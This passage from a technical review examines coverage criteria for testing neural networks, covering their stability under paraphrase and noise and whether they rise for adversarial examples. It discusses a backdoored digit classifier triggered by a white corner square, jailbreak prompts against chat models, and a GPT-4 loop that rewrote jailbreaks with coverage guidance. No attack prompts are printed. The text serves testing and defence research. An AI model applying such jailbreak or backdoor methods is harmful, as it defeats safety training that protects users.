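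Recent work has strengthened the case for neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in the feed-forward parts of language models are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. According to an IBTimes UK article on the essay, Cammarata estimated from a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's output) have one main job, roughly 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

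Cammarata also reinterpreted a standard example of polysemanticity, an image neuron that fires for both cat faces and car fronts. Both have a pointed, V-shaped outline, and the neuron also fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames. According to IBTimes UK, Cammarata says rounded shapes push its output in the opposite direction.

The size of the change depends on the comparison. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL in 2023 and now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against reading the results as a jump from 1.7% to 90%, because those figures aren't directly comparable. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely.

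If Cammarata is right, neuron criteria need an easy repair. NC counts only high outputs, so a strongly negative output never covers a neuron, even though it may serve a different function. A tester could count positive and negative outputs as separate targets, much as NBC already does for the upper and lower limits of a neuron's range.

Even a neuron that detected only one thing would be a coarse target, because a single picture of a cat would cover the "pointed shape" neuron without testing its response to cars. Nanda adds that a neuron with a clear meaning may play a different role in combination with another neuron, and a layer of 10,000 neurons has about 50 million pairs. This difficulty applies equally to learned features.

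## Does coverage stay the same when the input keeps its meaning?

A tester can check a coverage criterion, whether it counts neurons or learned features, by changing the inputs without changing their meaning and seeing whether the score changes. If coverage rises whenever someone rewords a question, a tester can reach a target by repeatedly rewording the same few questions, and the suite will look more thorough than it is.

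### Overlap and gain

One check compares an input $x$ with its altered copy $x'$. Write $A(x)$ for the set of units that $x$ covers. The overlap of the two sets is

$$J(x,x') = \frac{|A(x) \cap A(x')|}{|A(x) \cup A(x')|}$$

This measure, the Jaccard index, is 1 if both inputs cover exactly the same units and 0 if they have no unit in common.

The other check concerns the whole suite. For a criterion $C$, a suite $T$ and the set $T'$ of altered copies of its inputs, the gain is

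$$G = C(T \cup T') - C(T)$$

A perfectly stable criterion has a gain of zero.

In the four-neuron example, a tester who compares only coverage percentages can miss a change in which neurons are covered. Suppose input B is a paraphrase of input A. At a threshold of 0.5, A covers neurons 3 and 4, and B covers neurons 1 and 3. Neuron coverage (NC) is 50% for each, but the two inputs share only one of the three neurons they cover between them, an overlap of 0.33. Adding B to a suite that contains only A raises NC to 75%.

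If every copy covers the same units as its original, the gain is zero for any criterion that counts units covered by at least one input. But a gain of zero doesn't show that the copies cover the same units as their originals. If the suite also contained an input that covers neuron 1, adding B would not increase coverage, although B's overlap with A would still be 0.33. In a saturated suite, the gain is zero for any copy.

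The overlap and the coverage gain both need a baseline. Pei and colleagues counted the active neurons for pairs of digit images, and their counts correspond to an overlap of about 0.79 for two images of the same digit and 0.38 for images of different digits. A slightly brightened 7 should therefore overlap with its original by more than 0.79, since two separately written 7s already reach that. For the gain, the natural baseline is the rise in coverage from adding the same number of new, unaltered inputs. If altered copies raise coverage as much as new inputs do, the criterion doesn't distinguish repeated inputs from varied ones.

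### Who decides that the meaning is the same

A brighter photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but rotation can change an image's meaning, since a handwritten 6 turned upside down reads as a 9. *DeepTest* altered 1,000 road images by blur, brightness, contrast, rotation, scale, shear and translation (shifting the picture), and found that different alterations of the same image activated significantly different neurons. This helps testers raise coverage, but it means that a criterion that should ignore appearance fails, at least for blur and brightness. A shifted view of the road may call for a different steering angle, in which case the neurons should change.

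Whether a change preserves an input's meaning also depends on the task. Translating a news article doesn't change its topic, but it changes the right answer for a network that identifies languages.

Ren and colleagues count a changed input as noise if the network under test keeps the same prediction. This criterion is easy to apply, but it can accept inputs whose meaning has changed and reject inputs whose meaning has not. If someone changed "won" to "lost" in a match report, a news classifier would still label it as sports, so the altered report would count as noise despite its opposite meaning. The readable misspelling "medicwne" did not count as noise. Ren and colleagues report no check by human readers.

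Shuffling words is even more likely to change an input's meaning. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* used shuffled sentences as the text equivalent of noisy images. Ren and colleagues rejected word swaps when generating test inputs, because a swap can turn "I saw a man with a telescope" into "I saw a telescope with a man".

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, had people check the paraphrases instead. A language model paraphrased 300 English sentences and translated the paraphrases into Russian and Serbian. Two native speakers of each language judged whether the paraphrases kept the meaning and read naturally, and corrected those that failed. They accepted 96.0% of the English paraphrases without changes, 90.7% of the Russian and 70.7% of the Serbian. The two English reviewers agreed on every sentence they both judged, but the two Serbian reviewers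 agreed only moderately.

Serbian text can also be changed without anyone having to judge whether its meaning stayed the same. People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one script into the other without loss.

### What noisy copies add to a suite

Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly and added 5,000 noise samples. Another of their experiments can serve as a baseline, although they did not use it as one. It started with 2,500 texts of one class, to which they added 2,500 new texts from either the same class or another. The table gives the rise in coverage in percentage points. The noise column is an average for decoder-only models, including Llama-2, and the other two columns are for Llama-2 alone.

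| Criterion | Noise samples added | New texts of the same class added | New texts of another class added |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| NC, threshold 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| KMNC, 100 sections | 3.8 | 2.2 | 7.4 |
| NBC | 21.6 | 1.4 | 13.7 |
| SNAC | 21.8 | 3.6 | 16.0 |

NC at a threshold of 0.25 rose by only 0.2 points because it was nearly saturated. The original texts had already covered 96.6% of Llama-2's neurons, so the score could rise by at most 3.4 points. The small gain therefore does not show that the metric is stable.

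NC at a threshold of 0.5 is a better candidate for real stability. The original texts covered only 60.3% of Llama-2's neurons, so coverage had plenty of room to rise, and noise samples still added less than new texts did. Part of this difference may arise because the noise experiment began with twice as many texts, and each doubling of a suite tends to add less coverage than the one before.

Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) and strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) do not stay the same when the input keeps its meaning. Noise samples raised both by more than new texts from a different class did, even though the noise was added to a larger suite. Misspelled words are rare in the training data, so they probably push many neurons past the limits that these criteria use.

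K-multisection coverage (KMNC) becomes less stable as the number of sections grows. Suppose noise shifts a neuron's activation by 1% of its range, and the activation is equally likely to start anywhere in that range. With 10 sections, the activation moves to a different section about 10% of the time. With 100 sections, it does so almost every time. In the decoder-only models, noise raised KMNC by 0.4 points with 10 sections, 2.6 with 50 and 3.8 with 100. Some of this difference reflects saturation, since Llama-2 already scored 98.9% with 10 sections and had little room to rise. Adding sections to avoid saturation therefore makes the score more sensitive to noise.

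By contrast, adding noise samples lowered NeuraL Coverage (NLC) in all three types of model. For T5, it fell by 0.033 from 0.188, or about 18%. This is probably because new activations close to the average lower the variance, a known weakness of NLC.

### Are noisy copies less diverse?

In a second experiment, Ren and colleagues tested whether coverage ranks a varied suite above a repetitive one. The varied suite had 5,000 different texts. They built the repetitive suite by repeatedly altering a small subset of those texts until they had 5,000. They describe the subset both as 10% of the suite, which would be 500 texts, and as 100 texts, so each text had either about 10 or about 50 versions. A third suite contained even more versions of the same texts. They expected the varied suite to score highest, followed by the larger repetitive suite and then the smaller one.

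The scores followed this order in 26 of 33 configurations on classification tasks and 18 of 22 on text-generation tasks. NBC, SNAC and causal coverage scores followed it every time, and KMNC scores in 14 of 15 cases. NC scores deviated from it mainly at low thresholds, where saturation made the three suites' scores nearly equal. The table gives the coverage of Llama-2 on the classification tasks, in percent.

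| Criterion | 5,000 different texts | Larger repetitive suite | 5,000 repetitive texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 37.1 | 31.3 | 28.4 |
| KMNC, 100 sections | 87.5 | 83.8 | 77.8 |
| NBC | 45.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

The first and last columns support coverage, since 5,000 different texts score higher than 5,000 versions of a few texts. The middle column is evidence against it, because the larger repetitive suite adds only more versions of the same texts, yet its NBC is almost 10 points higher than the smaller one's. A criterion unaffected by meaning-preserving changes would give both repetitive suites about the same score, and Ren and colleagues would have recorded that result as a failure.

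The design comes from Yuan and colleagues, who had tried it on images. They chose 100 test images, added faint random noise to produce suites of 10,000 and 100,000 noisy copies, and measured how far each suite raised coverage above the level the training data had reached. The table shows the rise in KMNC with 10 sections on CIFAR-10, in percentage points.

| Network | 10,000 real test images | 10,000 noisy copies | 100,000 noisy copies |
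|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 8.9 | 40.0 | 40.5 |
| VGG16 | 7.3 | 55.3 | 55.5 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 10.4 |

These figures seem to conflict with Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that the older criteria respond to the number of inputs and not to their diversity. Ten times as many copies hardly changed KMNC, but on two of the three networks, noisy copies of 100 images raised it at least four times as much as 10,000 real photographs did. The training images had already covered most ordinary activations, and the noise probably produced unusual ones.

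NLC matched the expected order on all three of these networks. On Ren and colleagues' classification tasks, however, NLC and a variant that skips any input that would lower its score matched the expected order in only 3 of 6 cases.

Kim and colleagues reject the expected order. They point out that diversity depends on how one measures the distance between inputs. Two images can look alike to a person and still produce very different activations, so a noisy copy may be a new test for the network.

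To support this, they built suites from noisy copies of 100 CIFAR-10 images, varying only which 100 images they chose. They described each suite by a histogram of its activation values, averaged over the inputs, and compared it with the histogram of the full test set. For the comparison they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and increases the more they differ. They repeated the measurement on 20 retrained networks.

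| Choice of the 100 original images | Divergence of the noisy copies from the full test set |
|---|---|
| The image nearest the center of each of 100 clusters | 0.0000795 |
| Random | 0.0000587 |
| All from a single cluster | 0.0114 |

The activation histogram for copies from a single cluster was more than 140 times as far from the full test set's as the histogram for copies of cluster centers. So noisy copies of 100 varied images had almost the same activation histogram as 10,000 real images, and only copies of similar images differed substantially. Choosing the cluster centers carefully was no better than choosing at random. Kim and colleagues also grouped the test set into 40 clusters and covered them all with 40 images, one from each.

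The divergence measure makes this result easy to obtain, because an averaged histogram describes typical inputs. A random sample of 100 usually has nearly the same average as the set it comes from, but it misses most rare cases. If one image in 1,000 shows an unusual scene, a random sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including one, and adding noise to the other images won't produce it. Kim and colleagues' experiment refutes the claim that copies must always look less diverse, but it doesn't show that copies can replace varied inputs in a test.

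Ren and colleagues assume that altered copies of a few texts should get a lower score, while Kim and colleagues assume that the copies may deserve a high one. The 26 of 33 configurations support coverage only if we accept the first assumption. Kim and colleagues suggest ranking only nested suites, where each suite contains all the tests of the one before. That avoids the dispute about which suite is stronger, but it does not settle how much coverage should rise when the added tests are noisy copies.

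For some networks, noisy copies are harder tests. Pu, Song and Wang (2025), in *NCCR*, measured how much a network's neuron outputs change when random noise alters an image. They compared three networks of the same design, one trained on ordinary images and two adversarially trained. The outputs changed most in the network trained on ordinary images. Its accuracy on handwritten digits also fell from 99.17% to 85.32%, while the accuracy of the more robust adversarially trained network fell only from 98.53% to 97.70%. A tester using a coverage score that did not count the noisy digits would have missed this weakness. Testers also can't assume that stability measured on one network holds for another.

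### Learned features and rewording

Criteria that count learned features might be expected to do better, because a feature is supposed to stand for a concept and not for a particular wording. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested this with paraphrases. They define the sensitivity of feature $i$ as

$$S_i = \mathbb{E}_{x:\, i \in A(x)}\ \mathbb{P}_{x'}\big[\, i \in A(x')\,\big]$$

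where $x'$ is a random paraphrase of $x$. In words, they take the texts that activate the feature, paraphrase them, and calculate how often the paraphrases activate it too.

The sparse autoencoders were trained on GPT-2 and keep only the $k$ highest-scoring features for each token. Common features, active on at least half of the tokens, had a sensitivity of 0.998 in the smallest autoencoder and 0.956 in a larger one. Rare features, active on 0.5% to 5% of tokens, dropped from 0.650 to 0.585, which means a paraphrase switches off a rare feature about four times in ten in the larger autoencoder. Testers would most like to rely on rare features, since common ones are easy to cover and reveal little about what is missing from a test suite.

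Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497, whereas quadrupling the number of features in the autoencoder made almost no difference. With a larger $k$, many active features are only just above the cutoff, and a small change in wording pushes them below it. Paraphrasing deactivated 94.1% of the active features closest to the cutoff, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. Every criterion with a threshold, a top group or a section boundary probably has the same weakness, because a neuron that outputs 0.51 needs only a slight change to fall below a threshold of 0.5.

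Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, used a looser test. A language model read examples that activate a feature and wrote ten new texts of the same kind. For a feature that responds to "watermelon", it wrote new sentences about watermelons rather than paraphrases of the examples. On the model Gemma 2 2B, features fired on an average of 92% to 94% of the new texts when the autoencoder had about 65,000 features, and 85% to 87% when it had about a million.

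These averages leave out many features, including rare ones and those that did not fire reliably on shortened versions of their own examples. These exclusions removed 79% of features in the largest autoencoders. Among 1,347 features that were easy to interpret, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer. Human judges who didn't know where each text came from reviewed the texts that had failed to activate a feature and rated 79% of them as indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, so the new texts were rarely the cause of the failures.

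Tian and colleagues found that larger autoencoders had lower sensitivity even when the number of active features stayed about the same, but Huang and colleagues did not find this. The two studies used different models and different kinds of altered text, and it isn't clear from either study which difference explains the conflicting results.

Sensitivity counts only the features that disappear when an input is altered, but coverage rises because of the new features that the altered copy activates. Overlap accounts for both lost and new features. Karne measured overlap for features of Gemma-3-27B, averaged over all its layers.

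| What differs between the two texts | Mean overlap |
|---|---|
| Script only (Serbian in Latin and in Cyrillic letters) | 0.73 |
| Wording only (English sentence and its paraphrase) | 0.63 |
| Language only (Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic) | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording (English sentence and Russian paraphrase) | 0.39 |
| Everything, including meaning (English sentence and unrelated Russian one) | 0.13 |

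The features respond to meaning, since those of an English sentence overlap three times as much with those of its Russian paraphrase as with those of an unrelated Russian sentence. But even a lossless change of script leaves the overlap well below 1. Each text activated between 10 and 20 features. With 15 features per text, an overlap of 0.63 means that a sentence and its paraphrase share about 12 features and that the paraphrase activates 3 or 4 new ones. For 300 sentences, that is about 1,000 new activations. Because the autoencoder has 16,384 features, adding all the paraphrases could raise feature coverage by at most about 6 percentage points in a layer, and by less if other sentences already cover some of those features.

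Feature labels can hide this instability. Features whose labels describe content failed to activate on the same meaning in Serbian up to four times as often as in English. If a coverage report lists "deception" as covered because of an English test, a tester can't assume a Serbian translation of that test would activate the same feature.

### What would settle the question

A decisive experiment would use altered inputs that people have confirmed keep their meaning before anyone measures coverage, and would test typos, paraphrases, brightness changes and rotations separately. The researcher would first add new, unaltered inputs to a test suite to check that coverage can still rise. Starting again from the same suite, the researcher would then add an equal number of altered copies. If the copies raised coverage by a tenth as much as the new inputs did, the criterion would be fairly stable.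 If they raised it by as much or more, a suite could score high just by repeating inputs in altered form. The experiment should cover several networks, some robust to noise and some not, and report the overlap in coverage for each kind of change.

This would measure stability, but it would not show whether Ren and colleagues or Kim and colleagues have the right assumption about noisy copies. Mutation testing could help settle that. The researcher would count how many planted faults the original inputs expose, how many more the noisy copies expose, and how many more an equal number of new inputs expose. If the noisy copies reveal faults that the originals miss, coverage should rise when they are added, and a perfectly stable score would be a defect. If they reveal almost none, the 21.6 points that noise added to NBC do not reflect better testing.

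## Does coverage react to attacks or to any change in the input?

A valid coverage score should rise for attacks but stay the same when a change to an input preserves its meaning. These requirements conflict because an adversarial example usually has the same meaning to a human reader as the original input.

Comparing attacks with equally large input changes that don't alter the network's answer solves this problem. Coverage may then rise somewhat for harmless changes, as long as it rises clearly more when the answer changes.

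### Subtracting the effect of noise

Let $S$ be a suite of inputs that the network classifies correctly. Let $S_{adv}$ be the adversarial examples made from them, and $S_{noise}$ an equal number of noise samples. For a criterion $C$, the excess is the gain from attacks minus the gain from noise:

$$E = \big[C(S \cup S_{adv}) - C(S)\big] - \big[C(S \cup S_{noise}) - C(S)\big]$$

Suppose a test suite covers 50 of a network's 100 neurons. Adding 1,000 adversarial examples raises the total to 62, while adding 1,000 noise samples instead raises it to 60. The attacks therefore increase coverage by only 2 percentage points more than noise does.

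The subtraction works only if the two sets differ only in the network's answers. If the attacked texts have five altered words each and the noisy ones have one, the excess will be positive even for a criterion that only reflects the amount of editing. Ma and colleagues had no noise set to subtract in their early experiments with the boundary criteria.

### Attacks on text classifiers

Ren and colleagues ran the full comparison on language models fine-tuned for four tasks: sorting news by topic, judging film reviews, matching questions, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Besides noise samples, they added adversarial examples from three published attacks to the 5,000 original texts. DeepWordBug alters characters, TextFooler alters words, and TextBugger does both. The table gives coverage in percent.

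| Model and criterion | Original texts | With DeepWordBug | With TextFooler | With TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, NBC | 45.0 | 67.5 | 61.6 | 65.5 |
| BERT, NBC | 49.6 | 70.1 | 65.7 | 70.4 |
| Llama-2, KMNC with 100 sections | 87.5 | 92.1 | 90.6 | 91.3 |
| Llama-2, NC at 0.75 | 37.1 | 41.7 | 40.1 | 40.7 |

The jump in neuron boundary coverage (NBC) from 45.0% to 67.5% has to be compared with the effect of noise before it can count as strong evidence that the criterion picks up attacks. The next table compares the gains from attacks and noise in percentage points, averaged over three types of model: decoder-only models such as Llama-2, encoder-only models such as BERT, and the encoder-decoder model T5.

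| Criterion | Decoder-only: noise | Decoder-only: attacks | Encoder-only: noise | Encoder-only: attacks | T5: noise | T5: attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC at 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| KMNC with 100 sections | 3.8 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| NBC | 21.6 | 22.1 | 19.3 | 19.8 | 20.8 | 19.9 |
| SNAC | 21.8 | 22.6 | 19.4 | 20.1 | 20.6 | 20.9 |
| Causal coverage | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

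In the decoder-only models, noise raised NBC by 98% as much as attacks did. On T5, noise raised it more than attacks did. NBC depended far more on the choice of attack than on whether the model's answer changed. On Llama-2, DeepWordBug raised NBC by 22.5 points and TextFooler by 16.6, a gap of about 6 points, while attacks on the decoder-only models raised NBC by 0.5 points more than noise did.

In Ren and colleagues' tests of 11 criterion settings on three model types (33 cases), attacks raised coverage by an average of at most about 0.3 percentage points more than noise did. They report total gains of 2.849 from attacks and 2.757 from noise, a difference of 0.28 points per case, but their abstract gives 0.32%. The individual gains they print add up to smaller totals, 1.596 and 1.520, which yield 0.23 points. Two of the 11 settings are versions of NeuraL Coverage (NLC), which is not a percentage,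 and leaving them out gives 0.27 points.

One exception to this average is neuron coverage (NC) at a threshold of 0.75 in the decoder-only models, which attacks raised by more than twice as much as noise did. In the other two model types, attacks raised it by only 0.2 points more than noise did, so a tester couldn't count on a large difference in a new model.

The researchers also checked whether these small differences were consistent. They repeated each comparison on five random subsamples and ran a paired t-test, which divides the average difference $\bar{d}$ by its standard error:

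$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d / \sqrt{5}}$$

Here $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the five differences. A tiny difference gives a large $t$ and a small p-value if it is nearly the same in every run. Of the 33 cases, 16 had a p-value below 0.05 and ten did not. The researchers ran no test in the remaining seven because coverage was saturated. In one of the significant cases, k-multisection coverage (KMNC) with 100 sections in the encoder-only models, attacks raised coverage by 2.9 points and noise by 2.8 (p = 0.031). That difference may well be real, but it is too small to be useful to a tester.

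The p-value of 0.064 for NBC on T5 doesn't fit the reported gains. It comes from a test of whether attacks add more coverage than noise, but noise added more on average, so a one-sided test for a larger gain from attacks should have given a p-value above 0.5.

Ren and colleagues conclude that random alterations reach most of the uncovered regions, and that only a small fraction requires inputs that cause errors. This is plausible because when a classifier's top two answers are almost equally likely, a slight shift is enough to flip the answer, while the thousands of other values inside the network may change no more than they would for a harmless typo.

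The researchers matched noise to attacks by the kind of edit (character or word) but not by the amount of editing. The remaining 0.3-point excess is therefore too high if the attacked texts had more edits than the noisy ones, and too low if they had fewer.

### Replacing images instead of adding them

Usman and colleagues controlled for suite size by keeping every suite at 1,000 digit images and replacing 1% to 10% of them with adversarial examples made by the fast gradient sign method. As the share of adversarial images grew, coverage rose under ten of the 14 criterion settings. The exceptions were NC at thresholds of 0, 0.2 and 0.75, and the value-value version of MC/DC.

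This rules out suite size as the cause, but the count of ten shows only the direction of the change. Before comparing the criteria, the researchers divided each one's change by the difference between its largest and smallest changes over all the suites. A criterion that rose steadily from 40.0% to 40.1% would therefore score 1 for the last suite, the same as one that rose from 40% to 60%.

They also had no noise images, and their attack was strong, at 0.30 on a scale where 1 is usually the full range from black to white. In the clean suites, even the most frequently exceeded activation limit was exceeded by fewer than one input on average. With 100 adversarial images in the suite, the most frequently exceeded limit was exceeded by 69 inputs. Most of the attacked images evidently pushed the same neuron above its limit, which looks more like a common effect of the alteration than 69 separate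 faults. Random changes of the same strength might have had a similar effect.

Usman and colleagues also tested a network with a hidden fault from poisoned training data. It classified 98.6% of clean digits correctly, but only 10.4% of digits with a small white square in the corner of the image. Replacing clean images with these images raised coverage in only five of the 14 settings and lowered it in four. The five were NBC, strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC), both versions of KMNC, and top-k coverage with its larger setting. NC and MC/DC, the criteria closest to ordinary code coverage, gave no useful signal.

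Replacing 10% of the images clearly lowered accuracy, from 98.5% to 89.6% in the poisoned network and from 98.2% to 88.5% in the adversarial experiment. A tester who has labels can find these failures without coverage. Coverage would be more useful if it pointed to failures that the test suite doesn't yet contain.

### Harmless images altered by an attack

For image classifiers, the closest thing to a matched-noise comparison is in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*. Yuan and colleagues first confirmed that NBC, SNAC, one form of surprise coverage and NLC were all higher for adversarial examples than for ordinary test images. They suspected that some of these criteria responded to the alteration rather than the wrong answers, so they altered 1,000 test images with the same two attack methods, projected gradient descent (PGD) and Carlini/Wagner, but kept the network's answers unchanged.

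The table shows how much each set raised coverage above the level that the CIFAR-10 training images had reached. NBC increases are in percentage points, and NLC has no unit.

| Images added | NBC, ResNet50 | NBC, VGG16 | NLC, ResNet50 | NLC, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary test images | 0 | 0.27 | 1.03 | 403.95 |
| 1,000 images altered by PGD, answers unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 48.35 |
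| Adversarial examples from test images, PGD | 9.17 | 12.40 | 8.60 | 1,584.4 |
| 1,000 images altered by Carlini/Wagner, answers unchanged | 3.33 | 2.06 | 0.13 | 36.21 |
| Adversarial examples from training images, Carlini/Wagner | 3.94 | 5.03 | 2.4 | 931.0 |

Yuan and colleagues expected the altered images with unchanged answers to increase coverage, but by less than the ten times larger test set. NLC met this expectation for all six combinations of three networks and two attack methods, while NBC and SNAC never did. The researchers concluded that NBC and SNAC respond to how much an input differs from the training data, not to whether it reveals a fault.

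The Carlini/Wagner results support the view that coverage reacts to input changes in general, not only to attacks. On ResNet50, 1,000 harmlessly altered images raised neuron boundary coverage (NBC) by 3.33 points, almost as much as the 3.94 points from about 50,000 adversarial examples.

PGD images that didn't change the network's answer added nothing to NBC, while adversarial examples added 9 to 12 points. Yuan and colleagues counted the zero as a failure, but a criterion that responds only to changed answers would show the same pattern. The comparison is unfair, however, because one set is ten times the size of the other. PGD also changed the answer in over 98% of its attempts, so the images whose answers stayed the same probably received weaker alterations. The larger gain from adversarial examples could reflect stronger alterations rather than changed answers.

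Kim and colleagues see no reason to expect a set of failing inputs to have higher coverage than a broad set of ordinary ones. They point out that in ordinary software, a single test that reveals a bug usually covers less code than a full suite of passing tests. They also argue that an altered image with an unchanged answer lies closer to the point where the answer would flip. Such images could be good at catching errors that appear when developers train the network further.

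They checked this with mutation testing, using the tool DeepCrime to make 101 faulty networks (mutants) for CIFAR-10. The ordinary test images exposed 44 of them, and the same images, altered by an attack method but with their answers unchanged, exposed 46.

A difference of two mutants is good evidence that the altered images are not much worse as tests, though it doesn't show that they are better. It is weaker evidence against the order Yuan and colleagues proposed, because Kim and colleagues altered the whole test set, whereas Yuan and colleagues altered 1,000 images and gave the smaller number as one reason to expect lower coverage. The totals also don't show whether the two sets exposed the same mutants. If they exposed different ones, a suite with both would find more faults than either alone, and a rise in coverage would be justified.

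The mutant result also limits what the excess can prove. If harmless altered inputs expose planted faults, part of the gain from noise may reflect useful testing, and subtracting that gain discards all of it. The 0.3 points from Ren and colleagues are therefore strong evidence that the criteria can't single out attacks, but much weaker evidence that they are useless for finding other faults. Kim and colleagues complain that research on coverage has mostly equated faults with adversarial examples. Networks also give wrong answers on ordinary inputs, and developers make mistakes in code and training settings.

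### Jailbreaks compared with ordinary questions

For chat models, a fault is usually a harmful reply rather than a wrong label. Zhou and colleagues started with 1,500 ordinary queries, then added 500 paraphrases of ordinary queries, 500 direct requests for harmful content, or 500 jailbreak prompts derived from such requests. They did this for four models with 125 million to 27 billion parameters. The table shows the average percentage growth of each score in the attention parts.

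| Criterion | Paraphrases added | Direct harmful requests added | Jailbreaks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC | 3.2 | 6.2 | 15.2 |
| Top-k coverage | 7.5 | 11.3 | 17.4 |
| Top-k patterns | 33.0 | 24.6 | 33.0 |
| Cluster score of TensorFuzz | 24.1 | 23.3 | 45.9 |
| NLC | 2.8 | 1.7 | 44.0 |

These are relative changes. For Llama-2, NC began at 51% and grew by 18.9% of that value with jailbreaks, or about 10 percentage points.

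Top-k patterns did not separate jailbreaks from paraphrases, since both raised the score equally. Adding 500 queries to a suite of 1,500 raised the score by a third, in proportion to the suite's size, because almost every new query produced a new pattern. NLC shows a large average gap between jailbreaks and paraphrases, but the gap depends on the model. Jailbreaks raised NLC by 109% on the smallest model and 5% on Llama-2. Zhou and colleagues judge NC and top-k coverage the most dependable of the five metrics.

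They also define relative coverage growth, a measure much like the excess. It is the gain from jailbreaks minus the gain from paraphrases, divided by the starting coverage, with negative results set to zero. For NC, it ranged from 6% to 19% in the attention parts but only 0.8% to 4.3% in the feed-forward parts. In the feed-forward parts of Llama-2, direct harmful requests and jailbreaks each raised NC by 2.8%.

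Paraphrases of ordinary questions are a poor match for jailbreaks, though, because the two differ in topic, length and style as well as in whether they lead to a harmful reply. Direct harmful requests are a closer comparison because the jailbreaks in this experiment were derived from them. The gap in NC growth is 12 points when jailbreaks are compared with the paraphrases and 9 when they are compared with direct harmful requests.

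The unusual form of jailbreak prompts may explain much of what remains. Two of the four models, OPT-125M and Pythia-12B, had no safety training, so they had little refusal behavior for a jailbreak to overcome. Yet jailbreaks raised NC by 24.1% on Pythia, the largest increase for any model, compared with 7.5% for direct harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues suggest that in such models the difference may come from unusual templates and instructions or from more varied outputs. Separating the effect of a prompt's form from the effect of a successful attack would require also testing harmless questions in the same templates and jailbreaks that the model still refuses.

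Another experiment provides weak evidence that coverage gain is related to jailbreak success. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite jailbreak prompts for Llama-2 over five rounds. After each round, they continued with either the rewritten prompt that had raised coverage most or a random one. In the fifth round, coverage-guided selection produced 32 successful prompts and random selection produced 12. Both runs used the same kind of rewriting, so the prompts' unusual form alone can't easily explain the gap. But the experiment used one model and five starting prompts.

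### A score designed to ignore harmless prompts

Wei and colleagues designed the six RACC safety criteria to respond to successful jailbreaks but not to paraphrases or harmless prompts. They tested this with prompts from SorryBench and ORBench-Toxic, starting with a plain suite of harmful prompts and adding equal numbers of prompts of different kinds. The table gives the average percent change in coverage over three models for the RACC criteria and for the five older criteria that Zhou and colleagues had used.

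| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Older criteria, SorryBench | Older criteria, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | 5.8 | 11.0 | 8.8 | 7.9 |
| Paraphrases | 1.7 | 6.7 | 7.8 | 21.7 |
| Harmless prompts | 0.8 | 2.7 | 21.6 | 43.3 |
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.7 | 17.9 | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Harmless prompts raised the older criteria two to three times as much as successful jailbreaks did, so a tester who relied on those criteria could raise a safety suite's score by adding harmless questions, such as ones about cooking. RACC ranked the four kinds of prompts in the intended order on both collections.

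The averages exaggerate the contrast in places. NC started between 99% and 100% and hardly moved for any kind of prompt. The large increases in the older criteria came mostly from top-k coverage, top-k patterns and the TensorFuzz cluster score. On ORBench, top-k coverage started at about 5%, so a small absolute rise was a relative increase of 83%. The rise in neuron scores from harmless prompts is a defect only if the tester wants to measure safety testing specifically. The plain suite contained only harmful prompts, and questions on other subjects do exercise the model in new ways.

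Jailbreaks also raise RACC only modestly more than other harmful prompts do, by 1.9 points on SorryBench and 6.9 on ORBench. For the model Vicuna on SorryBench, there is almost no difference. Successful jailbreaks raised the RACC average by 7.63% and ordinary harmful prompts raised it by 7.62%.

A second task in the paper comes closer to a matched comparison because it mixed successful jailbreak attempts with failed ones, which made up 70 percent of the pool. The researchers ranked batches of prompts by how much each would add to coverage, then counted the successful prompts in the top half. RACC averaged 110 successes and the older criteria averaged 89. On Llama-2 the lead was smaller, 81 to 72. RACC therefore provides some information about which attacks succeed, but much less than checking the model's replies directly would.

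The choice of calibration prompts also affects the RACC score. When Wei and colleagues calibrated RACC on two categories of harm and tested it on two others, the score was 25% lower than for a suite from the calibration categories. They present this as proof that RACC tracks specific safety concepts rather than anything unusual, but it also means that effective attacks could get a low score if they target a kind of harm missing from the calibration prompts.

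### Detecting an attack is a different task

Zhou and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell jailbreaks from ordinary queries, using 2,500 of each, and it reached an average accuracy of 93.6%. Its input for each query is the number of active neurons in the attention part of each block of the language model, which makes 12 numbers for the smallest model.

This shows that activations contain information about attacks, but not that coverage measures how thorough a test suite is. The detector learns from labeled examples to recognize jailbreaks one query at a time, and it can use any difference in the counts, including a decrease, whereas coverage is computed over a whole suite and rises only when an input activates something new.

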